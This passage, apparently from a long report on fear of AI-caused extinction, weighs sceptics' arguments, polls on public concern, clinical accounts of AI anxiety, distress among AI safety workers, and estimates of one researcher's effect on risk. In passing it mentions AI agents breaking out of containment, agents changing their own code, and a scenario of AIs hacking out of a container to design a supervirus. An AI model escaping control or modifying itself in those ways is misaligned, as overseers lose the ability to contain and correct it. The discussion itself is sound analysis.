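The student had come to accept a belief that plenty of informed people think is wrong. Many of them said so in September 2026, after Coxon's resignation had frightened the public. Their replies mix three claims: that AI is unlikely to kill everyone, that the warnings are too vague to act on, and that people believe them for social or emotional reasons. Someone can accept any one of these without the others, because a vague warning may be correct and people sometimes reach a true belief for bad reasons.

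### Whether catastrophe is unlikely

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, concedes more than most critics do. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he accepts that superintelligence will presumably exist one day, though he doesn't think machines are trying to take over now or will any time soon. His main complaint is that nobody has carefully explained how a hostile superintelligence would get from wanting people dead to killing every one of them. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares made the best attempt, but finds that part of their book unconvincing. In his view, people who expect extinction are in effect predicting a war between humans and machines while knowing nothing about how wars work.

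In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, the technology blogger Nathan Hamiel (2026) tells readers to ask anyone who predicts extinction how it would happen. He discusses the well-known thought experiment of an AI that is told to make paperclips and destroys the world in the process. He thinks somebody would notice the factory going wrong long before that. The usual answer is that a superintelligence would find a way around the humans, which Hamiel calls "magic, not technology".

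That answer deserves more credit than he gives it. A beginner can be sure of losing to a chess program without knowing which moves it will play. But the beginner's confidence comes from the thousands of games such programs have won, and there is no similar record for a war between AI and humanity.

Suppose extinction requires four steps: people build a superintelligence, its goals conflict with ours, it gets enough power to act on them, and it kills everyone despite resistance. A person who gives each step a one-in-four chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, ends up with a total risk of 0.4%. A one-in-two chance at each step gives 6%, and a four-in-five chance gives 41%. These totals are close to the median answers of the superforecasters, the AI researchers and the Harvard audience. Those groups may not have reasoned this way, but moderate disagreements about each step can produce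 totals a hundred times apart.

Marcus's objection applies mainly to the last step. An AI taking permanent control would still be an existential catastrophe even if it left people alive, and the person who put each step at one in four would put the risk of an AI taking such control at 1.6%. The calculation also leaves out deaths from deliberate misuse of AI.

AI Impacts' question covered disempowerment as well as death, and Hamiel points out that the two are quite different. A reader who takes the survey's 5% as their own chance of being killed by AI has therefore misread it. Hamiel does put the chance of disempowerment above zero. He also cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which could not show in any of its scenarios that AI would definitely threaten humanity with extinction, but could not rule it out either. Hamiel thinks people hear "we can't rule it out" as "it might well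 happen". He is right that the phrase is compatible with a tiny probability, though it is also compatible with a larger one.

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that the danger comes from a much narrower source than "AI". He explains that an AI agent is an ordinary program running in a loop. It sends a language model a description of its goal and situation, carries out the action the model outputs, and repeats. Millions of programmers use such agents, and Newport says OpenAI checked tens of millions of records of coding agents and found no high-severity incidents. He worries about agents that run unsupervised for days with hacking tools, few limits on their actions, and a model without its usual safeguards. He believes agents of this kind caused that summer's break-outs.

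Newport doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, because the models' abilities are more uneven and limited than the companies suggest in their press releases. This part of his case is the most likely to become outdated, since the models keep improving. He also mentions reports that companies have let some agents change parts of their own code, one of the things that alarmed Coxon.

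A more durable argument allows for fast progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think that how quickly people and organisations change will limit how fast it transforms society. Narayanan and Kapoor had already described AI as a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). In medicine, one of their examples, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They complain that many AI executives, and some of the industry's fiercest critics, talk as if superintelligence would remove such obstacles.

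Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI is close to automating AI research, the step that many forecasts of sudden superintelligence depend on. AI has advanced rapidly on tasks whose answers are easy to check, but they see a widening gap between those tasks and open-ended ones. When they had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They take the possibility of automated research seriously enough that they plan to repeat the test with newer models.

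Their argument about obstacles is strongest where somebody has to agree to use the technology. A hospital can refuse a drug that has not been through a trial, but neither a terrorist nor an AI agent breaking into a computer network waits for approval. The argument is a good reason to doubt that ordinary life will be unrecognisable in three years, but a weaker reason to doubt that a disaster could come quickly. Kapoor and colleagues also want society to become more resilient, so that it can withstand harm from AI systems that nobody managed to make safe.

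### Whether anyone can act on the warnings

The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and complained that the posts offered no proof of specific negligence. Forlini, who quotes Lorenz, wanted emails or screenshots showing that executives had seen warning signs and ignored them. A regulator can investigate a particular test that went wrong but can do little with the statement that two companies are racing.

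Matthew Butterick, a lawyer and programmer who has sued AI companies over copyright, makes a similar complaint about newspapers in *Big AI to humanity* (2026). He discusses an opinion article's hypothetical scenario in which AIs hack their way out of a container and design a supervirus. He finds the hacking plausible and says it is already happening, but he calls such scenarios "primarily a vessel for fear" because they don't lead to any realistic change in policy.

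Marcus is fairer to Coxon than most of the critics, and he separates what Coxon could know from what Coxon could only guess. Coxon could say what people at the two companies believed, and Hubinger's reply confirmed it, but neither job gave Coxon special knowledge of how humanity might die. The posts are therefore good evidence that some AI developers fear extinction, but not that extinction is likely.

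Some critics focused on Coxon rather than the warning. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, repeated a report that Coxon had spent only about six weeks at Anthropic, or a few months at most. Marcus had seen false accounts of Coxon's time there. Even if Coxon was there only briefly, that would not show that the warning was wrong.

Vagueness makes a warning less useful without making it much less likely to be true. A vague warning can also distress the people who hear it. Tenbarge received many messages from anxious people after sharing a sceptical thread about Coxon on Instagram. Some could not understand why an industry would benefit from saying it was working towards human extinction.

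### Why the belief spreads

Critics often argue that fear attracts money. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that insiders who say their product could wipe out humanity are also saying that it deserves unprecedented investment. Hamiel calls this kind of claim the "human extinction humble brag". Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* likewise says that the industry imposed the story of extinction.

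Other sceptics think the fear is sincere. Marcus says investors put in billions more every time someone warns of doom, but he sees good reason to think that people at some of the companies mean it. Newport thinks the companies are acting against their commercial interests, out of a near-religious belief that superintelligence will either save the world or destroy it. A motive to exaggerate is a reason to discount what AI executives say about the power of their products, but it applies less to Coxon and Hinton, who had both left their companies.

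Kuran and Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade explains how a belief can spread without anybody planning it. "Availability" refers to people's habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. In a case like Coxon's, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. Somebody states a belief in public, in a form that is easy to remember.
2. People who hear it can recall it easily, so it seems more plausible to them.
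3. Some of them repeat it, and journalists and politicians respond to the interest.
4. Other people now hear it from several directions and find it more plausible still, although nobody has added any evidence.

Within about two days of Coxon's post, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", according to Lichtenberg. The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take the warning seriously, and Coxon appeared on television with Anderson Cooper. A frightened person could have come across all three in one week, though they all stemmed from the same warning.

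Lichtenberg also describes a related process, the information cascade, in which people sensibly stop relying on their own judgement. Suppose people decide one after another whether a technology is dangerous. Each has a private hint that is right two times out of three, and each hears what the earlier people decided. The first two get hints of danger and say so. The third gets a hint of safety, but reasons that two hints outweigh one and agrees with the first two people. Everyone afterwards is in the same position, so a thousand people may agree that the technology is dangerous because of two hints.

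The first two hints will both point to danger one time in nine if the technology is safe, and four times in nine if it is dangerous. In this example, a cascade of alarm is therefore four times as likely to start that way when the danger is real. The other 998 people add no evidence, so the crowd's agreement is worth as much as those two hints.

Agreement among insiders is harder to judge. Hubinger and Benton have evidence of their own, so they weren't just repeating Coxon. Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that more senior employees are generally more worried. This may be because senior people know more, or because people who already feared superintelligence were keener to join the field early and stay in it. Hamiel notes that Hubinger used to work at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute. Agreement among ten researchers is strong evidence if each became worried by a separate route,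 but it may count for little more than one opinion if the same few writers persuaded them all. Nobody has worked out where the insiders fall between these extremes.

The sceptics influence one another too, so counting the people on each side is a poor way to settle the matter. Hamiel refers his readers to Marcus, and Newport supports a boycott that Marcus called for.

The belief may also appeal to the people who hold it. Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that it is "incredibly attractive" to feel you have special knowledge that matters to the fate of the world. The belief can give life meaning and connect people to others who share it. Rodriguez recalled feeling a high when she first became convinced of existential risk, and enjoying the ideas almost as much as a good science fiction novel. Both share the fear, and neither was trying to debunk it. Special knowledge is also attractive in many other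 fields, including ones where the knowledge is sound.

### Old distress with a new object

A more personal version of this criticism came from inside the AI safety community. Valentine, who posts under that name, co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality in 2012 to teach people to reason better. He says he realised in 2020 that he had been using fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug". His essay "Here's the Exit" (2022) argued that many readers of LessWrong, a forum where much discussion of AI risk takes place, were doing the same.

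In his account, a person carries some older pain that they can't bear to feel. Thinking about the end of the world distracts them from it and gives their body's alarm an apparent cause. But the pain is still there, so the feeling returns and they need more of the distraction, much as a drinker may numb a sense of inadequacy without getting rid of it. At his worst, in 2015 and 2016, even how his organisation dealt with rubbish at its workshops seemed to him to affect whether humanity would survive, and he broke down before he managed to stop.

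Valentine said he was not denying the risk. He wanted people caught in this pattern to face the underlying feeling first, and he thought there was basically no point in their working on AI until they had at least become fully aware of it. Several readers objected that people can do good work while still coming to terms with their emotions.

Valentine also offered a test, which says that someone is not seeing reality accurately if their body is in a state of emergency but their survival doesn't depend on what they do in the next few minutes. One reader responded with the example of a person locked in a room who will die of thirst in a few days. The door has a five-digit code, and finding it by trial and error could take up to 28 hours. That person is in real danger and should start at once. A defender of Valentine replied that a pounding heart would still not help them open the door. The test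 may identify a useless reaction, but it can't show that the danger is imaginary.

Some readers recognised themselves in the essay, including one who still thought AI might kill everyone. Others had never felt the old distress it described but still expected AI to wipe out humanity, so that distress cannot fully explain the belief. Another reader complained that the argument would work against anyone who cared about anything, even a baseball team.

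Valentine returned to the subject in 2025 with a more tentative theory, in *Consider chilling out in 2028*. He suggested that many people in the community might carry pain from early infancy, and that they worsen one another's alarm by agreeing how terrible everything is. He admitted that this would be hard to disprove, and proposed a check. If the situation in January 2028 felt much as it did in 2025, with warnings still growing more dire but no actual doom, the community should seriously reconsider its focus. One person replied that most people with short timelines expected the decisive period to come later, perhaps between 2032 and 2037. They would also expect growing alarm without a catastrophe by 2028, so that outcome would not show which explanation was right.

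The theory is easier to test on one person than on a community. Someone who dreaded nuclear war, then climate collapse, and now AI has some reason to suspect that the dread came before the reasons for it. One reader of "Here's the Exit" described a history like that and traced it to a fear of dying. The content writer's account suggests the opposite, since her fear began with ChatGPT and grew as she read about it. She might still have been anxious by temperament, and AI might be dangerous in either case.

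### If the sceptics are right

A low probability means different things for private fear and for public policy. If the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100 is correct and the risk is spread evenly, an individual's chance of dying this way in any one year is about 1 in 20,000. People live with risks of that size without thinking about them every day. Someone who accepts the estimate has good reason to keep paying into a pension and to stop searching for new forecasts, though for a government the same figure still means an expected 30 million deaths.

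If the warnings are vague, a frightened person can wait for details before changing their plans because of a new one. If the belief has spread by repetition, they can ask where a claim started and whether the latest person to repeat it has added anything. Neither step is certain to calm them. Greenberg warns that "consider the evidence" is often unhelpful advice for this worry, because the people who have it have usually considered the evidence already.

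Hardly any of these sceptics think AI should be left alone. Marcus expects it to cause deaths and says the companies cannot be trusted to regulate themselves, according to Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*. Tenbarge is concerned about pollution from data centres, fake nude images and disinformation. Kapoor and colleagues want to reform institutions such as drug regulators so that society can benefit from AI as well as withstand it. Newport wants companies to stop strengthening the most dangerous kind of agent, and he suggests that Congress should act. He thinks stopping would cost the companies almost no revenue, though he gives no figures. Someone who agrees with him that superintelligence is not coming would still have a reason to write to a politician, as the Australian volunteers did.

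## How common and how severe the distress is

Fear of AI changed how the content writer lived. Nobody knows how many other people it has affected as badly, because most available figures measure something milder.

The number of people who believe that AI might cause extinction, or who tell pollsters they are concerned about it, doesn't show how many are distressed or have a clinical disorder. People can hold the belief and rarely think about it, or be concerned without being distressed. Distress means that the fear keeps coming back and disrupts sleep, concentration or enjoyment of things. Clinicians diagnose a disorder, such as generalised anxiety disorder or major depression, from a pattern of lasting symptoms that interfere with ordinary life.

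Journalists often treat believing that AI could destroy humanity as the same thing as being distressed about it. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported a Politico poll in which most people accepted that AI could destroy humanity, but people can accept that without being terrified. Two days earlier, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) had also described a poll result as fear. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), published the same day and perhaps about the same poll, reported only that about two-thirds of people saw at least a moderate risk.

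### How many people believe it

The American magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of these, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. According to The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. That leaves about 2% who expected extinction and put AI in their top two, or roughly one in 14 of those who expected it.

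The "don't care" in the title is an overstatement. A voter who can name only two issues may be frightened of AI but leave it out because they want politicians to deal with the cost of living first. Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, thinks the danger will stay theoretical for people until they see its effects in their own lives. Jain expects opinion to move quickly after that, as it did on abortion after the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade. Polls before the decision had given little warning of how badly it would hurt Republicans.

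Other polls have found belief to be far more common. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) adds that 63% thought AI was likely to become too advanced for humans to control. The gap between the October and June polls is probably due to their different questions and samples rather than to belief halving. "Somewhat likely" is also an easy answer to give about something a person has never tried to estimate.

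Many respondents to the Yahoo poll also seem not to have thought the subject through. Android Central reported that 61% of the same sample thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, yet 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for people to control. These figures add up to 124%, so at least 24% of the sample must have said both. The two beliefs can be reconciled, but it seems more likely that many people judged each statement separately.

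A commenter on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a post about an earlier poll, had warned against reading much into such answers. The commenter argued that people will answer questions about subjects they know nothing about, but that their answers are easily swayed and don't lead to action. Another commenter largely agreed, but took the results as a sign that the public would become very concerned once AI got more attention.

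### How many people are concerned

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI might "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In early 2023, 46% of the 20,810 adults surveyed were concerned (19% very and 27% somewhat). That total fell to 43% in November 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and 36% by the end of 2024 (MarketingProfs), then rose again in 2025.

The increase since 2023 has come from liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September 2026, reports that 61% of liberals are concerned, up from 42% in 2023. Among conservatives, the share barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Both groups saw the same three years of progress in AI, so some answers may reflect political loyalty as much as private fear.

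The question is also ambiguous. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million could truthfully say they are very concerned, because the outcome would be terrible, or not concerned at all, because it is unlikely. Many people who say they are concerned about AI also think something else is more likely to cause human extinction. When YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adults to pick up to three of the most likely causes, 55% chose nuclear war, 34% chose climate change and 16% chose AI, which also ranked behind pandemics and asteroids.

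Concern was high in the weeks after Coxon's resignation. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. The combined 73% is much higher than YouGov's figures, but the two aren't directly comparable because people can more easily be concerned that something could potentially threaten survival than that it will end the human race. Quinnipiac also found that 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

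By late October, a survey had found that Americans feared AI more than they feared a loved one becoming seriously ill or dying (Tangermann, 2026, *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI*). This doesn't mean that AI makes people suffer more than illness does. Most people's relatives are fairly well on any given day, and someone whose mother has just been diagnosed with cancer is unlikely to be thinking much about AI. A general fear of AI may also have nothing to do with extinction. In April 2026, researchers at King's College London found that 41% of 2,000 people in the UK agreed with the statement "I am afraid of AI" (14% strongly and 27% somewhat), but the statement didn't specify what they were afraid of.

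People choose milder words when a poll includes them. In the spring, YouGov (2026) gave 1,099 Americans a list of feelings about advances in AI and let them choose as many as they liked. The most common choices were "cautious" (54%), "concerned" (47%) and "skeptical" (38%).

In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, the website Greenberg founded, asked 403 Americans how concerned they were about AI's effects on society and on their own lives. In *Study Report*, Travis M. writes that 55% expressed high concern for society but only 35% did for themselves. Of the respondents, 43% were more concerned for society than for themselves, and only 2.4% were more concerned for themselves. Extinction would kill the respondents too, so anyone who mainly feared it should have been about equally concerned for both. Most people whose answers differed were probably thinking of other harms or had not connected the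 danger to their own future.

The participants then rated 16 specific worries. They were most concerned about misinformation, scams and authoritarian control. Superintelligence came 13th, though its average rating was still above "somewhat concerned". Half of the participants also read a longer description of each worry, which for superintelligence included the possible end of all life on Earth. Across the 16 worries, these descriptions made no clear difference to how concerned people were.

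People who were concerned about one of the 16 items also tended to be concerned about the others, and how worried people were in general accounted for about half of the variation in their answers. This makes it hard to study fear of extinction on its own.

### The Saudi study

The most alarming figures come from *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*, a medical study by Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024). They surveyed 300 people in Saudi Arabia between July and December 2023 and reported that 96% were anxious about death, 93% about meaninglessness and 88% about guilt. They warned of a potential "psychological pandemic".

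We can't use these percentages to estimate how common such anxiety is in Saudi Arabia or anywhere else. The researchers used a convenience sample, distributing their questionnaire on social media and accepting whoever answered. Half of the participants were in their twenties and another quarter were younger. People who already felt strongly about AI may have been more willing to answer. The researchers also excluded anyone who had ever been diagnosed with a mental disorder, so that other illnesses would not confuse the results. This is reasonable in some studies, but here it removed many of the people most likely to be badly affected.

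The wording is a bigger problem. Alkhalifah and colleagues used an existing set of 13 yes-or-no statements about existential anxiety in general, and put the words "In terms of recent Artificial intelligence development" in front of each. None of them mentions human extinction or any harm AI might do. For example, participants had to say whether, in terms of recent AI development, they often thought about death and felt anxious as a result. A person who feared death for any reason might well say yes.

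The scoring pushed the figures up further. Each theme had two or three statements, and the researchers seem to have counted a person as anxious about a theme if they gave an anxious answer to any one of its statements. For example, 63% said they often thought about fate and felt anxious because of it, but the published figure for anxiety about fate is 86%.

One result suggests that the questionnaire barely measured anxiety about AI. Nearly half of the participants, 143 people, said they were unaware of recent developments such as ChatGPT. They averaged 8.62 out of 13, and the people who had tried ChatGPT averaged 8.65. If AI had been causing the anxiety, people who had not heard of the latest systems should have scored much lower. The researchers could have checked this by giving some participants the same statements without the added words.

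The data also show signs of errors. The study gives the number of participants with jobs as 193, 97 and 175 in different places. It also reports that 82% of participants answered no to "I know life has meaning", which is hard to believe. The questionnaire was in English and most participants were Saudi, so some may have misread the statements that were worded in the opposite direction to the rest.

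In the study, people who strongly agreed that AI might soon replace them at work had an average score of 9.35, compared with 5.85 for those who strongly disagreed. This may only mean that anxious people worry about their jobs as well as about death, but it is another reason not to interpret the headline figures as fear of extinction.

### What clinicians see

Psychiatrists have only begun to describe the problem. *Artificial intelligence anxiety* (Jo, 2026) reviews the research and divides anxiety about AI into five kinds. Four concern keeping up with AI, losing one's job or role, being watched or judged by systems nobody can explain, and the blurring of the line between people and machines. The fifth is "existential and catastrophic anxiety about the future", the fear that AI could threaten human survival. Jo notes that people can develop this fear without directly experiencing harm from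 AI, through imagined scenarios, media coverage and warnings from prominent experts.

Jo describes AI anxiety as a response to stress rather than a diagnosis, and says it can set off or worsen anxiety, depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder in people who are already vulnerable. Jo says there is too little evidence to show whether it directly causes any mental disorder. In one of the few studies Jo could cite, stress about AI technology accounted for about 12% of the variation in anxiety among 217 Romanian adults. The study measured both only once, so it could not show which came first, and it used a general measure of stress about technology.

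Jo also describes the best-known questionnaire for AI anxiety, which covers learning to use AI, losing jobs to it, depending on it too much, and machines that seem human. It has no section on extinction, so even a national survey using it would not show how many people are distressed about that risk. Existing studies have mostly covered students, workers and users of technology, and Jo calls for research on whole populations to establish how common the anxiety is.

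Jo wants clinicians to check whether a patient's fear is out of proportion to the real threat, whether the patient is avoiding things because of it, and whether they can still tell what is real. Clinicians should also look at sleep, work, relationships and thoughts of suicide. Proportion is difficult to judge because experts disagree so widely about the threat. A patient's terror might seem excessive to a clinician who trusts the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100, but understandable to one who trusts Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade. Clinicians can agree much more easily on whether the patient has stopped sleeping or going to work.

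Therapists have started telling journalists that the subject comes up often. *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026) describes a New York Times article from 1 October in which Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon Valley, said that talking about fears of AI had become a regular part of her workday. She said she had "never seen an existential threat like this" in her years of practice, and that even clients outside technology raised it. Another therapist, Mark Wilkes, wrote in the Deseret News about "techistential dread", meaning the dizziness of not knowing whether a new advance will help or harm people.

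These accounts are good evidence that some people are troubled enough by AI to spend part of a therapy session on it, but they are little evidence of how many. Thompson works where the AI industry is concentrated, and all her clients already had some reason to be in therapy. A client who mentions AI because it was on the news that morning may be much less troubled by it than by a divorce. The quoted remarks also don't distinguish fear of extinction from fear of losing a job, which must be common in Silicon Valley. To measure the distress, a clinic would need to record how many new patients come mainly because of AI, what they fear and how ill they are, and compare the results with the year before. Coleman expects the number of anxious people in therapy to rise "exponentially" but gives no current figure.

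One psychotherapist who treats people in AI safety has described several typical cases of this distress, with details changed to protect the patients. In one, an engineer believes that AGI will bring either extinction or utopia, so he quits his job and wonders whether it is worth exercising or flossing. In another, an anxious woman tells her own therapist about the danger. The therapist treats her fear as irrational, and she becomes more anxious because nobody seems to understand her.

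### People who work on the problem

Greenberg's 2026 survey has the most detailed figures on severity, though it covers people who work on existential risk, AI, animal welfare and other causes that effective altruists consider important, not worried members of the public. Most were between 25 and 45 and had been in their field for less than ten years. The number who answered each question ranged from about 60 to 110 because some questions were optional and some people dropped out.

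Greenberg's team asked respondents which psychological difficulties on a list they faced because of their work. The median respondent ticked six. The most common was trouble switching off after work, at 68%, followed by impostor syndrome (the secret fear of not being good enough for one's position) at 60%, burnout at 59%, guilt at 56%, and anxiety or worry at 54%. Fewer ticked loneliness or isolation (32%), hopelessness or depression (29%), difficulties with other people (28%) or fear of death (22%).

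Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that 52% of respondents thought their difficulties did at least moderate harm to their effectiveness at work, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving their work. Yet very few seemed to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depressive disorder. Rodriguez was surprised and asked whether the questionnaires might have missed something. Greenberg replied that those two disorders are particular patterns of symptoms, and that people can struggle a great deal without having either.

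His answer fits how such questionnaires work. Someone who can't stop thinking about work in the evenings and feels guilty on holiday would tick several items on Greenberg's list. But they would usually need several other symptoms as well, on most days for weeks, to reach the threshold for a disorder. Rodriguez had also spoken to therapists who treat people in these fields. They described a long-lasting, low-level state of emergency in which people keep checking the news and feel they can't slow down.

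The percentages are rough, because with 80 respondents, chance could move a figure such as 54% by about 11 points in either direction. Selection could move it much further. People who were struggling had more reason to fill in the survey, but people who had left the field or were too ill to work were less likely to be included, which may be one reason so few respondents seemed to have a disorder. The published results also combine people working on all the causes, so they don't show whether those working on AI were worse off than those trying to end factory farming.

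### Whether the cause is the risk or the job

A member of the Effective Altruism Forum who was anxious about AI summarised the survey's results, called the problem a big one and suggested remedies such as peer support groups. A reader from outside the field questioned whether work on AI safety was unusually harmful to the people doing it. The reader suspected that people were drawn to the romantic explanation that they suffer because the fate of the world rests on them. The reader's more mundane explanation was that AI safety had recreated the conditions of early academic life, with long hours, competition for status, perfectionism and uncertain careers.

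To support this, the reader used GPT to collect figures on PhD students and postdocs:

| Difficulty | Greenberg's respondents | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off from work | 68% | 78% ranked work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| Impostor syndrome | 60% | 42% often had impostor thoughts |
| Anxiety | 54% | 17% in one study and 39% in another had symptoms of an anxiety disorder |
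| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 24% in one study and 27% in another had symptoms of depression |
| Loneliness | 32% | 24% were severely or very severely lonely |
| Leaving | 45% had considered leaving or cutting back | 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health |

Hardly any row compares the same thing in both groups, even though the groups look alike. Ticking "anxiety or worry" is much easier than reaching a threshold for an anxiety disorder, so the difference between 54% and 17% may mean very little. The loneliness figure came from about 200 doctoral researchers in Berlin during the COVID-19 pandemic, when most people were lonelier than usual. The academics' figures come from half a dozen studies, so they don't describe any one group.

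Another reader drew the opposite conclusion from the same table. This reader argued that academia is known for low pay, too many PhDs and insecure jobs, whereas AI safety is fairly well funded. If people in AI safety are just as unhappy without those pressures, the reader reasoned, something else must be making them unhappy, most obviously constantly thinking about catastrophe. The first reader answered that AI safety does have those pressures, since many people in it move between short fellowships and grants while competing for scarce permanent jobs.

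Greenberg's list somewhat supports the explanation based on working conditions. The most common difficulties were trouble switching off, impostor syndrome and burnout, all familiar in other demanding jobs. Fear of death, the one most obviously connected to extinction, was the least common difficulty reported. But respondents who feared extinction may have ticked "anxiety or worry" instead, and those who worked on animal welfare had no special reason to fear death.

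The two explanations may also be parts of a single one. Another commenter pointed out that people in this field work so hard because they believe the stakes are enormous, and that this belief also causes their stress. Someone who thinks humanity has five years left may take an insecure job, work every weekend, compare themselves with brilliant colleagues and wear themselves out. Without that belief, they would not have taken the job or worked that way. The psychotherapist's cases include both kinds of trouble: the woman whose therapist dismissed her fear, and a graduate who applied to many AI safety organisations, was rejected by all of them and took an ordinary job that made him sad.

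A better comparison would have to vary the belief and the working conditions separately. Researchers could give the same questionnaire to four groups:

- people in AI safety on short contracts;
- people in AI safety with permanent jobs;
- machine learning researchers on short contracts who don't expect a catastrophe;
- machine learning researchers with permanent jobs who don't expect one either.

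The groups would need to be similar in age, pay and hours. If insecure work is the main cause, both groups on short contracts should be more distressed than both groups with permanent jobs, whatever they believe about AI. If the risk from AI is the main cause, both AI safety groups should be more distressed, even those with secure jobs. If insecure work and AI risk make each other's effects worse, people in AI safety on short contracts should be more distressed than the two separate effects added together would predict.

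Even this would not rule out that anxious people are more likely to go into AI safety. To check that, researchers would have to survey people before they enter the field and again a year or two later, including those who applied and were turned away. These rejected applicants would be especially useful to study because they share the belief but don't have the job. They are also more like the content writer than anyone in Greenberg's survey is.

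## How much one person could change the odds

Whether a rejected applicant has lost a real chance to help depends on how much one more worker would lower the risk. Several people have tried to estimate this, including Hazem Hassan, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania who had planned to start a company and give his income away. According to 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026), effective altruism gradually gave him a sense of dread about AI, and he began to think there was little excuse for choosing any career other than AI safety.

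A forecast by a group of sceptical superforecasters had particularly struck Hazem. They gave AI a 7.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, which could mean either the deaths of more than half of humanity or a collapse in average happiness, so the figure isn't comparable with the 0.38% for extinction. Hazem pictured a game in which two people each pick a number from one to 13, and half of everybody dies if the numbers match. He told the magazine that if he could lower the chance to one in 13.1, it would obviously be worth it.

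The change in Hazem's example would lower the probability of existential catastrophe by about 0.06 percentage points, or almost 590 microdooms. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million change in that probability. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, averting one microdoom saves 8,000 lives on average.

In *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, Hazem (2026) tried to calculate what one more researcher would achieve. He found only one earlier attempt, published by Jordan Taylor in 2022, but there are several others, and their estimates differ by factors of thousands.

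### Marginal effect and replaceability

Someone deciding whether to join a field needs to know their marginal effect, the change made by adding one more person. This is usually smaller than the average effect, which is the field's whole achievement divided by the number of people in it. Taylor's calculation originally used the average. A commenter objected that 500 people would have much more than half as good a chance of averting disaster as 1,000 people, so the second 500 must add less than the first. Taylor agreed and added a correction.

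Replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have done the same work anyway, can shrink the effect further. Hazem had already encountered this problem when he set up a service that helped students in his community apply to college. He gave it up because every place his clients won would otherwise have gone to someone else, so he had done good only if his clients were better than the people they displaced.

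Someone who takes a job in AI safety may add less than one person's work to the field. Suppose an organisation has money for one researcher and hires someone who is 10% more productive than the runner-up. The organisation gains only a tenth of a researcher's work by hiring them instead of the runner-up, although the runner-up may do something useful elsewhere. Most published models leave this out and count each recruit as one more person in the field.

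### A model with diminishing returns

One post on the Effective Altruism Forum calculates the marginal effect in microdooms. Its writer supposes that an ideal workforce of N people would lower the risk by some amount, a, and that the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of people working. The simplest formula of this kind says that n people lower the risk by

R(n) = a × ln n / ln N

where ln is the natural logarithm. When n equals N, the fraction is 1 and the reduction is the full amount, a. Every doubling of the workforce adds the same amount, so going from 100 people to 200 helps as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000. Adding one person to a workforce of n changes the total by

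R(n + 1) − R(n) = a × ln(1 + 1/n) / ln N ≈ a / (n ln N)

because ln(1 + 1/n) is very close to 1/n when n is large.

The writer set *a* at 20 percentage points and *N* at 100,000, and assumed an existing workforce of 350. The natural logarithm of 100,000 is about 11.5, so one more worker lowers the risk by 0.2 / (350 × 11.5), or about 0.00005. That is just under 50 microdooms, and the post reports 49. Hazem's change from one in 13 to one in 13.1 would take about twelve such workers.

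Nobody knows the size of the ideal workforce, but it makes little difference to the estimate. Raising it from 100,000 to 10 million lowers the estimate from 50 microdooms to about 35. The size of the existing workforce matters far more, because doubling it halves the effect of the next person to join.

### Counting the workforce

The figure of 350 was uncertain when the writer used it. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people* estimated that about 400 people were working directly on the problem, with a 90% chance that the true number was between 200 and 1,000. The formula gives 87 microdooms for 200 people and 17 for 1,000.

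The count of 1,100 comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which lists organisations and estimates how many full-time staff at each work on AI safety. About 600 did technical research and 500 did other work, such as policy and advocacy. The technical workforce had been growing by about 21% a year. The analyst found organisations with the help of an AI research tool, then visited their websites to estimate staff numbers.

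A count made this way has errors in both directions. Apart Research appears twice in the list, once with 10 staff and once with 40. The list includes 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, though someone who works there thought perhaps only a quarter of them worked on the relevant risks. But an academic pointed out that the list misses researchers whose employers don't call themselves AI safety organisations, and expected these omissions to outweigh the extra names.

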